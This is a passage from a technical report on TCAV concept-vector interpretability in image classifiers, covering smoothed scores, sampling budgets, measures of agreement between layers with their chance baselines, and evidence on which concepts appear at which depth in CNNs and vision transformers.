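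$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

A sensitivity far above zero still counts as almost 1, one far below zero as almost 0, and one near zero as about one half. The number $\kappa$ controls how sharply this value changes around zero, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior knowledge of the sensitivity.

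For the four invented zebra images used to introduce the TCAV score, turning the vector by 21 degrees reduced the ordinary score from 0.75 to 0.5. If each sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same turn reduces the smooth score only from 0.70 to 0.60.

The smooth score doesn't remove all the instability. For a neutral concept with $\kappa = 1$, a single image's vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, a third of the hard vote's, but using more images doesn't reduce it further. Smoothing also had little effect on the order of concepts in the bird experiment, so it affects the size of a score more than the ranking.

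### Spending a fixed number of images

An analyst with a limited supply of random images can fit one vector to all of them, or split them into batches, fit a vector to each and average the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend one large set for a stable vector and several modest batches for a stable TCAV score. When they split 2,000 random images into more batches, the variance of the average score fell roughly in proportion to the number of batches.

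Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches give noisier vectors, which pull the expected score towards one half. They recommend fitting one vector to all the images and using the smooth score. Their formulas can be used to compare the options with 400 images for fitting and an invented image whose sensitivity is weakly positive ($\mu/\sigma = 0.05$), so the correct vote is 1.

| Method | Average vote | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
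|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, ordinary vote | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Ten vectors from 40 images each, average of ordinary votes | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| One vector, smooth vote with $\kappa = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Splitting the images into batches makes the result much steadier but moves it further from the correct vote, and the two effects almost cancel out. The recommendations differ mainly because they are meant for different purposes. Batches are better for getting a score that another analyst can reproduce, while a single vector with a smooth vote is better for finding out whether the true sensitivity is positive.

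Neither method makes up for a shortage of positive images. For independently drawn images, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of a difference-of-means vector as

$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-} + \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+}$$

where $n_-$ and $n_+$ are the numbers of negative and positive images, and $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the covariances of their activations. With 50 of each and equal covariances, going from 50 to 500 negatives removes 45% of the variance, and even an unlimited supply would remove only half. To see the other half, the analyst has to redraw the positives too.

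It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on positives when they are scarce. If the two sets vary equally and a positive image takes $c$ times as long to obtain as a negative one, using $\sqrt{c}$ negatives per positive gives the lowest total variance for a given amount of time. For example, if checking and labelling a positive takes 25 times as long as drawing a random image, the best ratio is five negatives to one positive.

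An analyst comparing layers should use the same positive and negative images at every layer, so that different draws can't cause a disagreement. Noise can still cause one if the batches are small. Suppose $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.2 for every image at one layer and 0.1 at another, so the true sensitivities are positive at both. With batches of 50 images, the expected TCAV scores are 0.92 and 0.76, which looks like a real difference. With batches of 500, they are 1.00 and 0.99. Repeating the comparison with larger batches is a simple check, because a gap that narrows is at least partly due to noise.

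## What it can mean for two layers to agree

According to Rane and colleagues, adjacent layers of a network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept. Noise and flawed probe images cause some of this disagreement, but its rate also depends on how the analyst defines it. Suppose "striped" scores 0.55 for the zebra class at one layer and 1.0 at another, with a null score of 0.5 at both. One analyst could report that the layers agree, because both scores indicate that stripes favour the class, while another could report a gap of 0.45, nearly half the scale.

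Research on TCAV uses four notions of agreement, each with its own measure.

| Notion | What the analyst compares | Measure | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect | The concept vectors of two layers | Consistency error | 0 |
| Same side | The scores of several layers with their null scores | Layer consistency score | 1 |
| Close scores | The scores of two layers | Agreement score | 1 |
| Small spread | The scores of all tested layers | Standard deviation, coefficient of variation, range ratio | 0 |

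### Vectors with the same effect

The strictest notion concerns the vectors themselves. Let $a$ be an image's activations at an earlier layer, and let $T$ be the part of the network that turns them into the activations of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector $u$ at the earlier layer and a vector $v$ at the later layer consistent if, for every input,

$$T(a + u) = T(a) + v$$

Adding $u$ at the early layer then produces the same activations at the late layer as adding $v$ there, so the logits are the same too.

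Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $T$ has a special form. They rearrange the equation to $v = T(a+u) - T(a)$ and differentiate with respect to $a$. The vector $v$ is the same for every input, so its derivative is zero, which leaves

$$T'(a + u) = T'(a)$$

The slope of $T$ therefore repeats with every step of $u$. A repeating slope consists of a constant average, $M$, and a part that averages to zero over each step. Integrating both parts gives

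$$T(a) = Ma + p(a) + b$$

Here $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is a periodic function with $p(a+u) = p(a)$. Substituting this form into the first equation gives $v = Mu$. A concept vector can't be zero, so the linear part $M$ can't be zero either.

The proof assumes that $T$ has a slope everywhere. Many networks contain a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a corner at that point. A shorter argument gets round the problem. Pick any matrix $M$ for which $Mu = v$, and define $p(a) = T(a) - Ma$. Then

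$$p(a+u) = T(a) + v - Ma - Mu = p(a)$$

so $p$ is periodic, and no calculus is necessary.

If $T$ is linear, every vector $u$ has a consistent partner, $Mu$. The two have the same sensitivity for every image, because a small step along $u$ produces a small step along $Mu$ in the later layer. Their TCAV scores are therefore identical.

This link with TCAV can fail when $T$ has a periodic part. For a single activation with $T(a) = a + \sin(2\pi a)$, a step of exactly 1 always raises the output by 1, so the vectors $u = 1$ and $v = 1$ are consistent. But at $a = 0.5$ the slope is $1 - 2\pi$, or about −5.3, so a tiny step in the same direction lowers the output. TCAV uses tiny steps, so it could give opposite results at the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic function that repeats along a concept vector.

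A ReLU shows how consistency usually fails. Suppose the vector $u$ lowers an activation by 2 just before the ReLU. An activation of 3 falls to 1, a change of −2. An activation of 1 would fall to −1, but the ReLU returns 0, so the change is only −1, and no single $v$ can equal both −2 and −1. Consistency fails for a similar reason with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the output, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

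The proof requires consistency for every possible activation, whereas a network meets only some of them. If every image had an activation above 2, lowering it by 2 would pass through the ReLU unchanged. Whether two vectors are nearly consistent in practice is therefore something to measure, and Nicolson and colleagues do so with the consistency error:

$$\epsilon = \lVert T(a+u) - (T(a) + v) \rVert$$

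They typically scale each vector to 1% of the average length of the activations at its layer, so that the shifted activations still resemble real ones. The size of the error is hard to interpret by itself, so they compare it with two benchmarks. The lower benchmark is the smallest error they can reach by adjusting $v$ with gradient descent. The upper benchmark is the error they get from random directions and from vectors fitted to random images.

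The lower benchmark shows how much of the error a better choice of $v$ could remove. In the ReLU example, $v = -1.5$ misses both changes by 0.5, and no other value has a smaller average error. Some error remains because the network turns the same early shift into different late shifts for different images. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, ordinary concept vectors had errors between the two benchmarks, and even the optimised vectors had some error.

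Two vectors can have the same TCAV score even when the consistency error is above zero. If an early step raises the zebra logit by 1 for some images and by 2 for others, while the late step raises it by 1.5 for all of them, both vectors have a TCAV score of 1. The other three notions compare only the scores.

### Scores on the same side of the null score

Nicolson and colleagues introduced the layer consistency score to measure how often layers disagree about the direction of an effect. Each layer has its own null score. If the concept's TCAV score is above the null score at $k$ of $L$ layers, the layer consistency score is

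$$\left| 2\left(\frac{k}{L} - 0.5\right) \right|$$

This measure is 1 if all the layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, it is 0.75 if one layer is on the opposite side from the rest, 0.5 if two are, and 0.25 if three are. With an odd number of layers $L$, an even split is impossible, so the lowest value is $1/L$.

The formula ignores how far each score is from the null score, so a score of 0.51 counts as much as a score of 1. Nicolson and colleagues say the measure applies to significant scores, although the formula has no term for significance. Their results suggest that they left out layers without significant scores. With all eight ImageNet layers included, the only possible value below 0.2 would be 0. Yet seven of the 96 concept-class pairs had values below 0.2, and only two of the 96 (2.1%) had a value of exactly 0. A four-to-three split among seven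 significant layers, for example, would give 0.14.

Leaving out layers without a significant score prevents noise from counting as disagreement, but it can also hide a real difference. If a concept has a significant score at only one layer, the layer consistency score is 1 because there is no other layer to compare. This could happen with "striped" and "tiger" in the ResNet-50, where a late layer showed an effect and earlier layers did not. Reports should therefore give the number of significant layers alongside the score.

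### Scores that are close together

Aslam and colleagues needed a different measure because they wanted to use the penultimate layer's score in place of earlier layers' scores. For that, the scores have to be close in value, not just on the same side of the null score.

They start with a threshold $\alpha$ and treat a concept as present at a layer if its TCAV score is above $\alpha$. Two layers agree about a concept if it is present at both or absent at both. For a library $\mathcal{C}$, the share of concepts on which they agree is

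$$A(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[ I(s_c > \alpha)\, I(t_c > \alpha) + \big(1 - I(s_c > \alpha)\big)\big(1 - I(t_c > \alpha)\big) \Big]$$

where $s_c$ and $t_c$ are the concept's scores at the two layers, and $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the threshold, so Aslam and colleagues integrate over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

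Suppose a concept scores 0.6 at one layer and 0.9 at the other. For thresholds below 0.6, it is present at both layers. For thresholds of 0.9 or more, it is absent at both. The layers disagree only for thresholds in between, so they agree over a length of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. For any two scores $s$ and $t$, the same reasoning gives

$$\min(s,t) + \big(1 - \max(s,t)\big) = 1 - |s - t|$$

The agreement score is the average of this over the library:

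$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - |s_c - t_c|\big)$$

The agreement score is also the probability that a threshold chosen at random would put a concept's two scores on the same side. The layer consistency score uses only one threshold, the null score, so its average over the library equals $A(0.5)$ for two layers with a null score of 0.5. The agreement score gives a threshold of 0.95 as much weight as one of 0.5, although few analysts would dismiss a concept for scoring 0.94.

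Aslam and colleagues compare each layer only with the penultimate layer, but these scores can still limit how much other layers differ from each other. If two layers each have an agreement score of 0.9 with the penultimate layer, their agreement with each other is at least 0.8, because their gaps from the penultimate layer add up to no more than 0.2 on average. If each has a score of 0.5, they could agree with each other perfectly or not at all.

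### Scores that vary little across all layers

To compare all the tested layers at once, He and colleagues use measures of spread. The standard deviation describes how far the scores typically are from their mean. The other two measures are relative:

$$\text{coefficient of variation} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}, \qquad \text{range ratio} = \frac{\text{max} - \text{min}}{\text{max}}$$

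For two layers, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so one minus twice the standard deviation gives the agreement for that concept.

The range ratios in the published table do not match this formula, which can't give more than 1 for scores between 0 and 1. The table contains values of up to 1.576. He and colleagues seem to have divided by the mean instead of the maximum. For "dotted" in GoogLeNet, multiplying the listed ratio by the listed mean gives a range of 1.576 × 0.463 = 0.73. The same calculation gives a whole number of hundredths, apart from rounding, for all 27 ordinary TCAV ratios, which would be very unlikely if the denominator were anything else.

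None of these measures uses the null score. A concept that scores 0.5 at every layer has no spread, so a small spread is not evidence that the concept matters. The same caution applies to methods that train concept vectors to have low variance across layers.

### Where the measures conflict

The following invented pairs of scores, with a null score of 0.5, show how far the measures can diverge.

| Scores at two layers | Agreement | Layer consistency | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
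|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 and 1.0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the null score, so the layer consistency score counts them as complete disagreement, just like scores of 0 and 1. The agreement score is more sensible here, since the concept appears to have no consistent effect in either layer. A significance test would probably remove both layers' scores before anyone calculated their consistency.

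Whether two layers with scores of 0.55 and 1.0 agree depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the analyst only needs to know whether the concept tends to favour the class, the layers agree, provided that 0.55 is significantly above the null score. If the analyst wants to use one score in place of the other, they don't agree, because the concept raises the logit for 55% of the images at one layer and for all of them at the other.

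Reversing a concept vector changes the sign of every sensitivity, so layer scores of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 0.1, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. The layers are equally close in both cases, but the coefficient of variation is more than five times as large for the low scores because their mean is smaller. The range ratio has the same flaw. Both measures make concepts that count against a class look less stable than concepts that count in its favour, so the standard deviation is the safer choice for a library that contains both kinds.

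### Layers that allow only scores of 0 and 1

Some layers can give only TCAV scores of exactly 0 or 1, which affects every comparison that includes them. This happens when all the operations after a layer are linear, as they are after the penultimate layer. These operations combine into one weighted sum, so every image has the same sensitivity to a given concept vector. A sensitivity of zero gives a score of 0 because, as Schnoor and colleagues note, TCAV counts only positive sensitivities.

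Average pooling is linear, so the result applies to both the average-pooling layer of a ResNet-50 and the last convolutional block before it. The result doesn't apply to the last pooling layer of VGG16, because fully connected layers with ReLUs come after it.

If difference-of-means vectors are computed from the same probe images, the last convolutional block and the average-pooling layer of a ResNet-50 must agree. Averaging the activations over images and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first, so the vector at the pooling layer is the pooled version of the vector at the convolutional block, and the two have the same sensitivity. Their agreement score is 1 whatever the network has learned, so it is not evidence that the network represents the concept stably. Linear classifiers fitted separately at each layer may disagree.

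Nicolson and colleagues exclude layers followed only by linear operations from their measurements of layer consistency, arguing that TCAV relies on sensitivities that differ between images. Their melanoma example does include such a layer, however. Aslam and colleagues use the average-pooling layer as their reference because its sensitivities don't differ between images, so a single dot product gives a vector's score and there is no need to compute a gradient for every image.

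The choice of reference changes what the agreement score measures. An earlier layer with a score of $t$ has an agreement of $t$ if the reference score is 1, and $1-t$ if it is 0. An earlier layer at which the concept favours the class for 75% of the images can therefore have an agreement of at most 0.75, even if that percentage is exactly right. Agreement is highest for earlier layers whose scores are saturated on the correct side.

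Averaging over several vectors makes intermediate scores possible at the reference layer. As in the melanoma example, the mean is the share of vectors that point towards the class, so a mean of 0.6 describes uncertainty about the direction of the concept vector. At an earlier layer, the same mean could come from 30 nearly identical vectors that each raise the logit for 60% of the images. The agreement between the two layers would be 1, although their scores have different causes.

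Saturated scores are also common in practice. Rahman and colleagues found that 95.8% of the scores Captum's TCAV software produced with its default settings were exactly 0 or 1.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two unrelated sets of scores can have an agreement score close to 0.7, even though 0.7 sounds high. The chance levels below were calculated for this report from the definitions, not taken from the papers.

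Suppose the scores at two layers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a threshold $\alpha$, both scores are above it with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, and neither is with probability $\alpha^2$. The expected agreement is

$$\int_0^1 \big[(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\big]\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If each score is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two scores match half the time, so the expected agreement is 1/2. Other assumptions give very different values.

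| Independent scores at two layers | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Anywhere between 0 and 1, equally likely | 0.67 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely, at one layer; any scores at the other | 0.50 |
| 1 with a probability of 90%, otherwise 0 | 0.82 |
| The mean of 30 scores, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 0.90 |

When most concepts in a library were chosen because they fit the class, two layers can match on most concepts even if the exceptions differ. If each layer scores 1 on nine in ten concepts, independently of the other, their expected agreement is 0.82.

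Meaningless vectors reach an agreement of 0.90 because their scores are averaged. Each vector's score is a coin toss, but the mean of 30 tosses is usually close to 0.5, so the means at two layers are close to each other. The vectors for a real concept are not independent, because they share their positive images, so 0.90 is only a rough guide. Still, concepts with no detectable effect at either layer can clearly raise the agreement score, and an average that includes them may be high even if the layers disagree about the concepts that matter.

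For the layer consistency score, suppose each layer is equally likely to be above or below its null score. Over eight layers, the expected value is

$$\frac{1}{2^8}\binom{8}{4} = \frac{70}{256} \approx 0.27$$

All eight layers would fall on the same side about once in 128 tries. The expected value is 0.31 for seven layers and 0.50 for two, so scores based on different numbers of layers are not directly comparable. The range of the scores also tends to grow with the number of layers, which makes disagreement look worse. For independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 1/3 for two layers and 7/9 for eight.

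Layers in a real network are not independent, because each builds on the output of earlier ones and a flaw in the probe images can push all their scores the same way. An analyst can get a more realistic baseline for agreement scores by shuffling the concepts many times, each time comparing every concept's score at one layer with a randomly chosen concept's score at the other. If the real agreement is barely higher than the shuffled agreement, it comes mostly from the layers having similar typical scores, not from the same concepts scoring higher than others at both layers.

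### How the library changes the average

The agreement score is an average over the library, so it changes with the mix of concepts even if the network stays the same. Consider an invented library of ten concepts, eight of which have an agreement of 1.0 between two layers and two of which have an agreement of 0.5. The average is

$$\frac{8 \times 1.0 + 2 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.9$$

With two concepts at 1.0 and eight at 0.5, the average is 0.6. Aslam and colleagues highlight agreement scores above 0.75, so only one of the two libraries would exceed that threshold, even though the network, the layers and the agreement for each kind of concept are the same for both.

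The number of pairs matters as well as the mix. The library of Aslam and colleagues has only four ImageNet pairs, so the average would fall by 0.25 if one pair's scores went from matching exactly to being 0 at one layer and 1 at the other.

In a two-class network, extra pairs may count the same gap twice. If the scores for the two classes are $s$ and $1-s$ at every layer, the gap between two layers is the same size for both classes.

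Averages of the layer consistency score and the standard deviation depend on the library in the same way. An analyst can publish the score of every concept at every layer, or at least a separate average for each kind of concept, so that readers can work out what the average would be for a different mix of concepts.

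## Simple and abstract concepts at different depths

A network transforms its activations at every step, so a layer that responds to edges and patches of colour may have no equivalent of the "car" that a later layer represents. All the measures of agreement count a gap between two layers as a shortfall, but there may be concepts on which the layers should not be expected to agree.

### Readable, influential and the same in content

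A concept is readable at a layer if a linear classifier can detect it in the activations. It is influential if moving the activations along its vector changes the class logit. It has the same content at two layers if its vectors at both layers represent the same aspect of it. Analysts can easily confuse these properties because they use the same word, such as "striped", when describing all three.

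An early layer may contain the information needed to detect a concept even if a linear classifier cannot detect it there. Later layers compute their activations entirely from earlier ones, so an early layer must already contain whatever information a late classifier uses to detect a car. At the early layer, though, a flat boundary may be unable to separate images with cars from images without them.

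The chain rule of calculus shows what has to differ when two layers disagree. Let $a$ be an image's activations at the early layer, $T$ the part of the network between the two layers, and $h$ the part that turns the late activations into the class logit. A tiny step along the early vector $u$ moves the late activations by $J(a)u$, where $J(a)$ is the matrix of slopes of $T$ at $a$. The sensitivities at the two layers are then

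$$S_{\text{early}} = \nabla h\big(T(a)\big) \cdot J(a)u \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{late}} = \nabla h\big(T(a)\big) \cdot v$$

Both contain the same gradient, so they can have opposite signs only if $J(a)u$, the early "striped" vector carried forward through the network, points in a different direction from the late "striped" vector $v$. Saying that a network ignores stripes at an early layer and uses them at a later one is therefore misleading. Noise or a flawed set of images could explain the difference in direction, but so could a real difference in what the two vectors represent.

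It is therefore reasonable to expect two layers to agree when the layers between them turn the early vector into something close to the late one. This is more plausible for neighbouring layers than for distant ones, and for concepts that both layers can represent in the same way. Most research on concepts and depth measures readability, which bears on this question only indirectly.

### Colours throughout, objects later

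Kim and colleagues used the accuracy of their concept classifiers to estimate where a network learns each concept. On held-out images, accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for concepts more abstract than colour, such as people and objects, rose towards the output.

Differences in layer size could explain part of that rise. In a ResNet-50, the first convolutional stage outputs 802,816 activations, eight times as many as the last. With more activations, a classifier trained on a few dozen images is more likely to fit accidental patterns, so its accuracy on new images may be lower at early layers for any concept that isn't obvious.

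In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) largely avoided this problem by averaging each channel over all positions before fitting their classifiers. They tested 1,189 Broden concepts in AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. Performance still generally improved with depth, and colours were again the notable exception.

Kim and colleagues' TCAV scores also varied with depth. Stripes influenced the scores for zebras in earlier layers, whereas the effect of a racial concept on the ping-pong ball class grew stronger towards the output. This fits the idea that a network represents textures before people. But scores for any concept tend to saturate near the output, because few non-linear steps remain. The late rise in the racial concept's effect is therefore weaker evidence for this idea than the early effect of stripes, which saturation near the output can't explain.

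### What single channels respond to

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched single channels in AlexNet with labelled regions of pictures. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the last layer.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, gives counts for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The counts are based on human descriptions rather than the automatic matching. Raters described each channel after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and the table includes only channels whose description passed a second check by raters.

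| What the channel responds to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Material or scene | 0 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Channels with a confirmed description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

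Colours fall from 63% of the described channels at the first layer to 6% at the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The number of colour channels barely changes between the second and third layers, but their share halves because many more channels respond to other things.

These counts are compatible with the finding that colours remain readable throughout, because a concept can be spread over many channels. Fong and Vedaldi found that classifiers using a whole layer did at least as well as the best single channel for 85% to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer. Even for colours, combinations of channels outperformed single channels by a factor of up to four.

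They also measured how many of the last layer's 256 channels were needed to outline a concept in a picture. Performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A late layer can therefore contain plenty of information about colour even if hardly any of its channels are devoted to colour. For example, a channel that responds to red fire engines counts as an object channel but still carries some information about red.

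The distinction between simple and abstract concepts also matters when choosing a concept library. Raters accepted 37% of network dissection's automatic labels at AlexNet's first layer, compared with 71% at its last. According to Bau and colleagues, Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the interpretable channels at the first layer. A Broden library may therefore lack labels for much of what an early layer encodes.

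Depth also separates parts from whole objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes. Channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Channels two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, the most kinds of part at any layer.

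The same study tested the influence of channels by setting them to zero. For "ski resort", the four most important channels in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the 20 most important channels it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing. Removing channels gives stronger evidence of their influence than finding that they match a readable concept, but the researchers removed channels only in that layer, so the results do not show how influence changes with depth.

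The depth at which a concept appears depends on both the concept and what the network learned to do. In the 2017 experiments, a network trained to add colour to colourless photographs had almost no colour detectors in its last convolutional layer. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors there but relatively few object detectors.

### The same order in vision transformers

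The design of a convolutional network encourages this order. An early filter covers only a small patch of the picture, so it can't respond to a whole car. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, but every layer contains a step called self-attention that can combine information from all of them, so in principle even the first layer could represent large objects.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers nevertheless follow much the same order. The paper studied four transformers with the same design, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons (single outputs, comparable to channels), but with different training. One learned from labelled pictures, one (CLIP) from pictures with captions, and two (DINOv2 and MAE) from pictures alone.

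The researchers named the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, which finds the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and uses CLIP to choose the word that fits them best. The method needs no labelled concept images, so they could use a very large vocabulary, the 20,000 most common English words. They used 113,305 pictures from ImageNet and Broden.

Many neurons have no clear meaning, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those that matched their word better than the average for the layer. This left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer and 1,450 different words across all the networks. They sorted the words into categories using two chatbots and corrected the results by hand.

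| Category | Words | Examples | Where the neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | green, turquoise | The largest category in the first layer, almost absent from the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | dotted, woven | Mainly early and middle layers |
| Objects and machines | 449 | violin, telescope | Few early, many late |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | elephant, mushroom | Few early, many late |
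| Places and buildings | 270 | library, cabin | Fairly even, with a peak in DINOv2's middle layers |
| Activities | 154 | golf, cooking | Fairly even, but about 25% of CLIP's late neurons |
| Abstract words, names and unknown | 204 | habit, firefox | Under 5% for each group at every layer |

Colours make up only 3% of the words but are the largest category in the first layer, so the number of colour words can't explain their lead. The last row shows that the concepts this field calls "abstract" are only modestly so. Words for truly abstract ideas, such as "habit", rarely fit a neuron at any depth.

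Early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts each, and late layers had about twice as many. Early and late layers had similar numbers of labelled neurons, but neurons in early layers often shared a label. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labelled pictures, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice. A ResNet-50 had a similar progression from colours through textures to objects, with more textures in its middle layers than the transformers had.

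In a second test, which did not depend on the words or categories, Dorszewski and colleagues used another network, trained on human ratings, to score the visual complexity of the five pictures that activated each neuron most. The average score rose steadily with depth in three of the transformers. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers and dipped slightly before rising again at the end.

Two limits of the study affect comparisons between layers. The researchers kept the better-matched neurons at each layer, whatever the layer's overall quality, so the similar numbers of labelled neurons do not show that all layers are equally interpretable. Each label also describes a single neuron, so the near absence of colour labels from the last layer does not mean that a "red" vector would fail there. The same is true of AlexNet.

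Further training can change this pattern. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the transformers further to classify blood cells, the late layers encoded fewer different concepts. Across the networks, colours and textures became more common, while objects, organisms and activities became rarer. So an analyst working on medical images can't assume that simple concepts belong to early layers just because they do in the ImageNet version of the same network.

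The order may also be specific to images. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) studied a network that makes predictions from tables of hospital data. The neurons that best matched diagnoses came from initial, middle and final layers.

### One label, different content

None of these results directly shows that a concept vector's content changes between layers. Nicolson and colleagues looked for such a change with DeepDream, a technique that generates pictures to produce chosen activations in a network. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the dot product between the picture's activations and a concept vector. The resulting picture shows the visual features that most increase this dot product.

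They did this for several concepts at successive layers of a ResNet-50. For "car", the pictures from earlier layers contained many square, box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car. Those from later layers contained whole sections of cars. They conclude that the TCAV score at each layer measures sensitivity to "a different version of the concept".

If they are right, there is no reason to expect the scores to match. A step towards "box-like shapes" at an early layer may become evidence for cars at a late one, but also for crates, windows and buildings. The step could then have a weak or even negative effect on the logit for a class of car, even though the vectors at both layers came from the same photographs of cars.

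The pictures are only suggestive evidence. Each activation at an earlier layer depends on a smaller patch of the image, so DeepDream will tend to produce small, repeated shapes there whichever vector it is given. Some of the contrast between boxes and cars may therefore come from the layers rather than the vectors. DeepDream also produces pictures unlike any photograph, and a vector could behave differently on ordinary photographs.

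Sorting real photographs would be a useful complement. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and a concept vector, and the pictures of stripes closest to a "CEO" vector were pinstripes. An analyst could rank one fixed set of photographs with the "car" vector from each layer. If crates and buildings ranked high at an early layer but only cars did at a late one, the analyst could see the difference in content without any artificial images.

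### What an accuracy threshold removes

To exclude bad comparisons, analysts often set a minimum accuracy for the concept classifier, such as the 90% that Nicolson and colleagues use. In the network they trained on drawn shapes, classifiers detected colours easily at every layer but were less accurate on shapes and textures at one early layer, so the researchers left that layer out.

Such a rule keeps failed measurements from being counted as disagreement, which would make the network look more inconsistent than it is. If the early vector for "car" is mostly noise and the late one is good, a gap between their scores shows only that the early measurement failed.

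However, a 90% cut-off is much stricter than needed to exclude noise. On 100 test images, half of them positive, a classifier that guesses will get about 50 right, give or take 5. One that gets 85 right has clearly detected something, but it would be discarded under this rule. The cut-off is also unreliable with so few images, because a classifier whose true accuracy is 88% would pass about a third of the time. The same concept could therefore pass at one layer and fail at the next by chance.

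The rule also affects some concepts more than others. Colours tend to pass at every layer, while objects may pass only at later ones. The rule then removes comparisons between early and late layers for abstract concepts, which are the most likely to show a difference in content. Suppose "car" scores below the null score at the first three of eight layers and above it at the other five, giving a layer consistency score of 0.25. If the classifiers at the first three layers reach only 85%, the rule removes them and the score becomes 1.

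An accuracy threshold can therefore raise measured agreement without any change in the network, though it doesn't always, since some of the excluded scores might have agreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues do not report what their consistency scores would be with a lower threshold, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also tested only late layers of the ResNet-50, partly because they expected later layers to represent more complex concepts. Their results for that network therefore provide little evidence about agreement between its early and late layers.

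For some concepts, the threshold could remove late layers instead. In the melanoma network, accuracy for dark borders and dark corners fell in later layers, probably because both concepts depend on position in the image, which the later vectors distinguished less clearly.

Low accuracy can also come from too few training images. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi found 133 concepts that the best single channel detected better than a classifier using the whole layer. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images. For such concepts, an analyst who applies an accuracy threshold may be selecting more for the number of images available than for what the network represents.

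Passing the threshold also does not ensure that layers agree. Accuracy was above 96% for "striped" at every layer tested in the ResNet-50, and above 93% for shapes at every included layer of the network trained on drawn shapes. The scores for "striped" and "cross" still differed between layers. A linear classifier can separate the images well at two layers while relying on different aspects of the concept at each.

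Accuracy is therefore most useful when reported beside each score, so readers can see which comparisons rest on weak vectors. If an analyst wants a single average, it helps to calculate it once for the concepts that pass the threshold at every layer and again for every concept that classifiers detect better than chance at every layer. A large gap between the two averages would show that the threshold, and not only the network, affects the agreement.

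## Measured agreement and how it varies with the concepts tested

Testing many concepts in one network is the simplest way to see how much the choice of concepts matters, because the layers and the fitting method stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues did this with their ImageNet library at eight layers of a ResNet-50, and with Elements, their dataset of drawn shapes, in a small convolutional network.

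| | ImageNet | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes | 16 and 6 (96 pairs) | 10 and 69 (690 pairs) |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 2 | 38 |
| Pairs below 0.2 | 7 | 38 |
| Pairs at 0.5 or lower | 13 (14%) | 158 (23%) |

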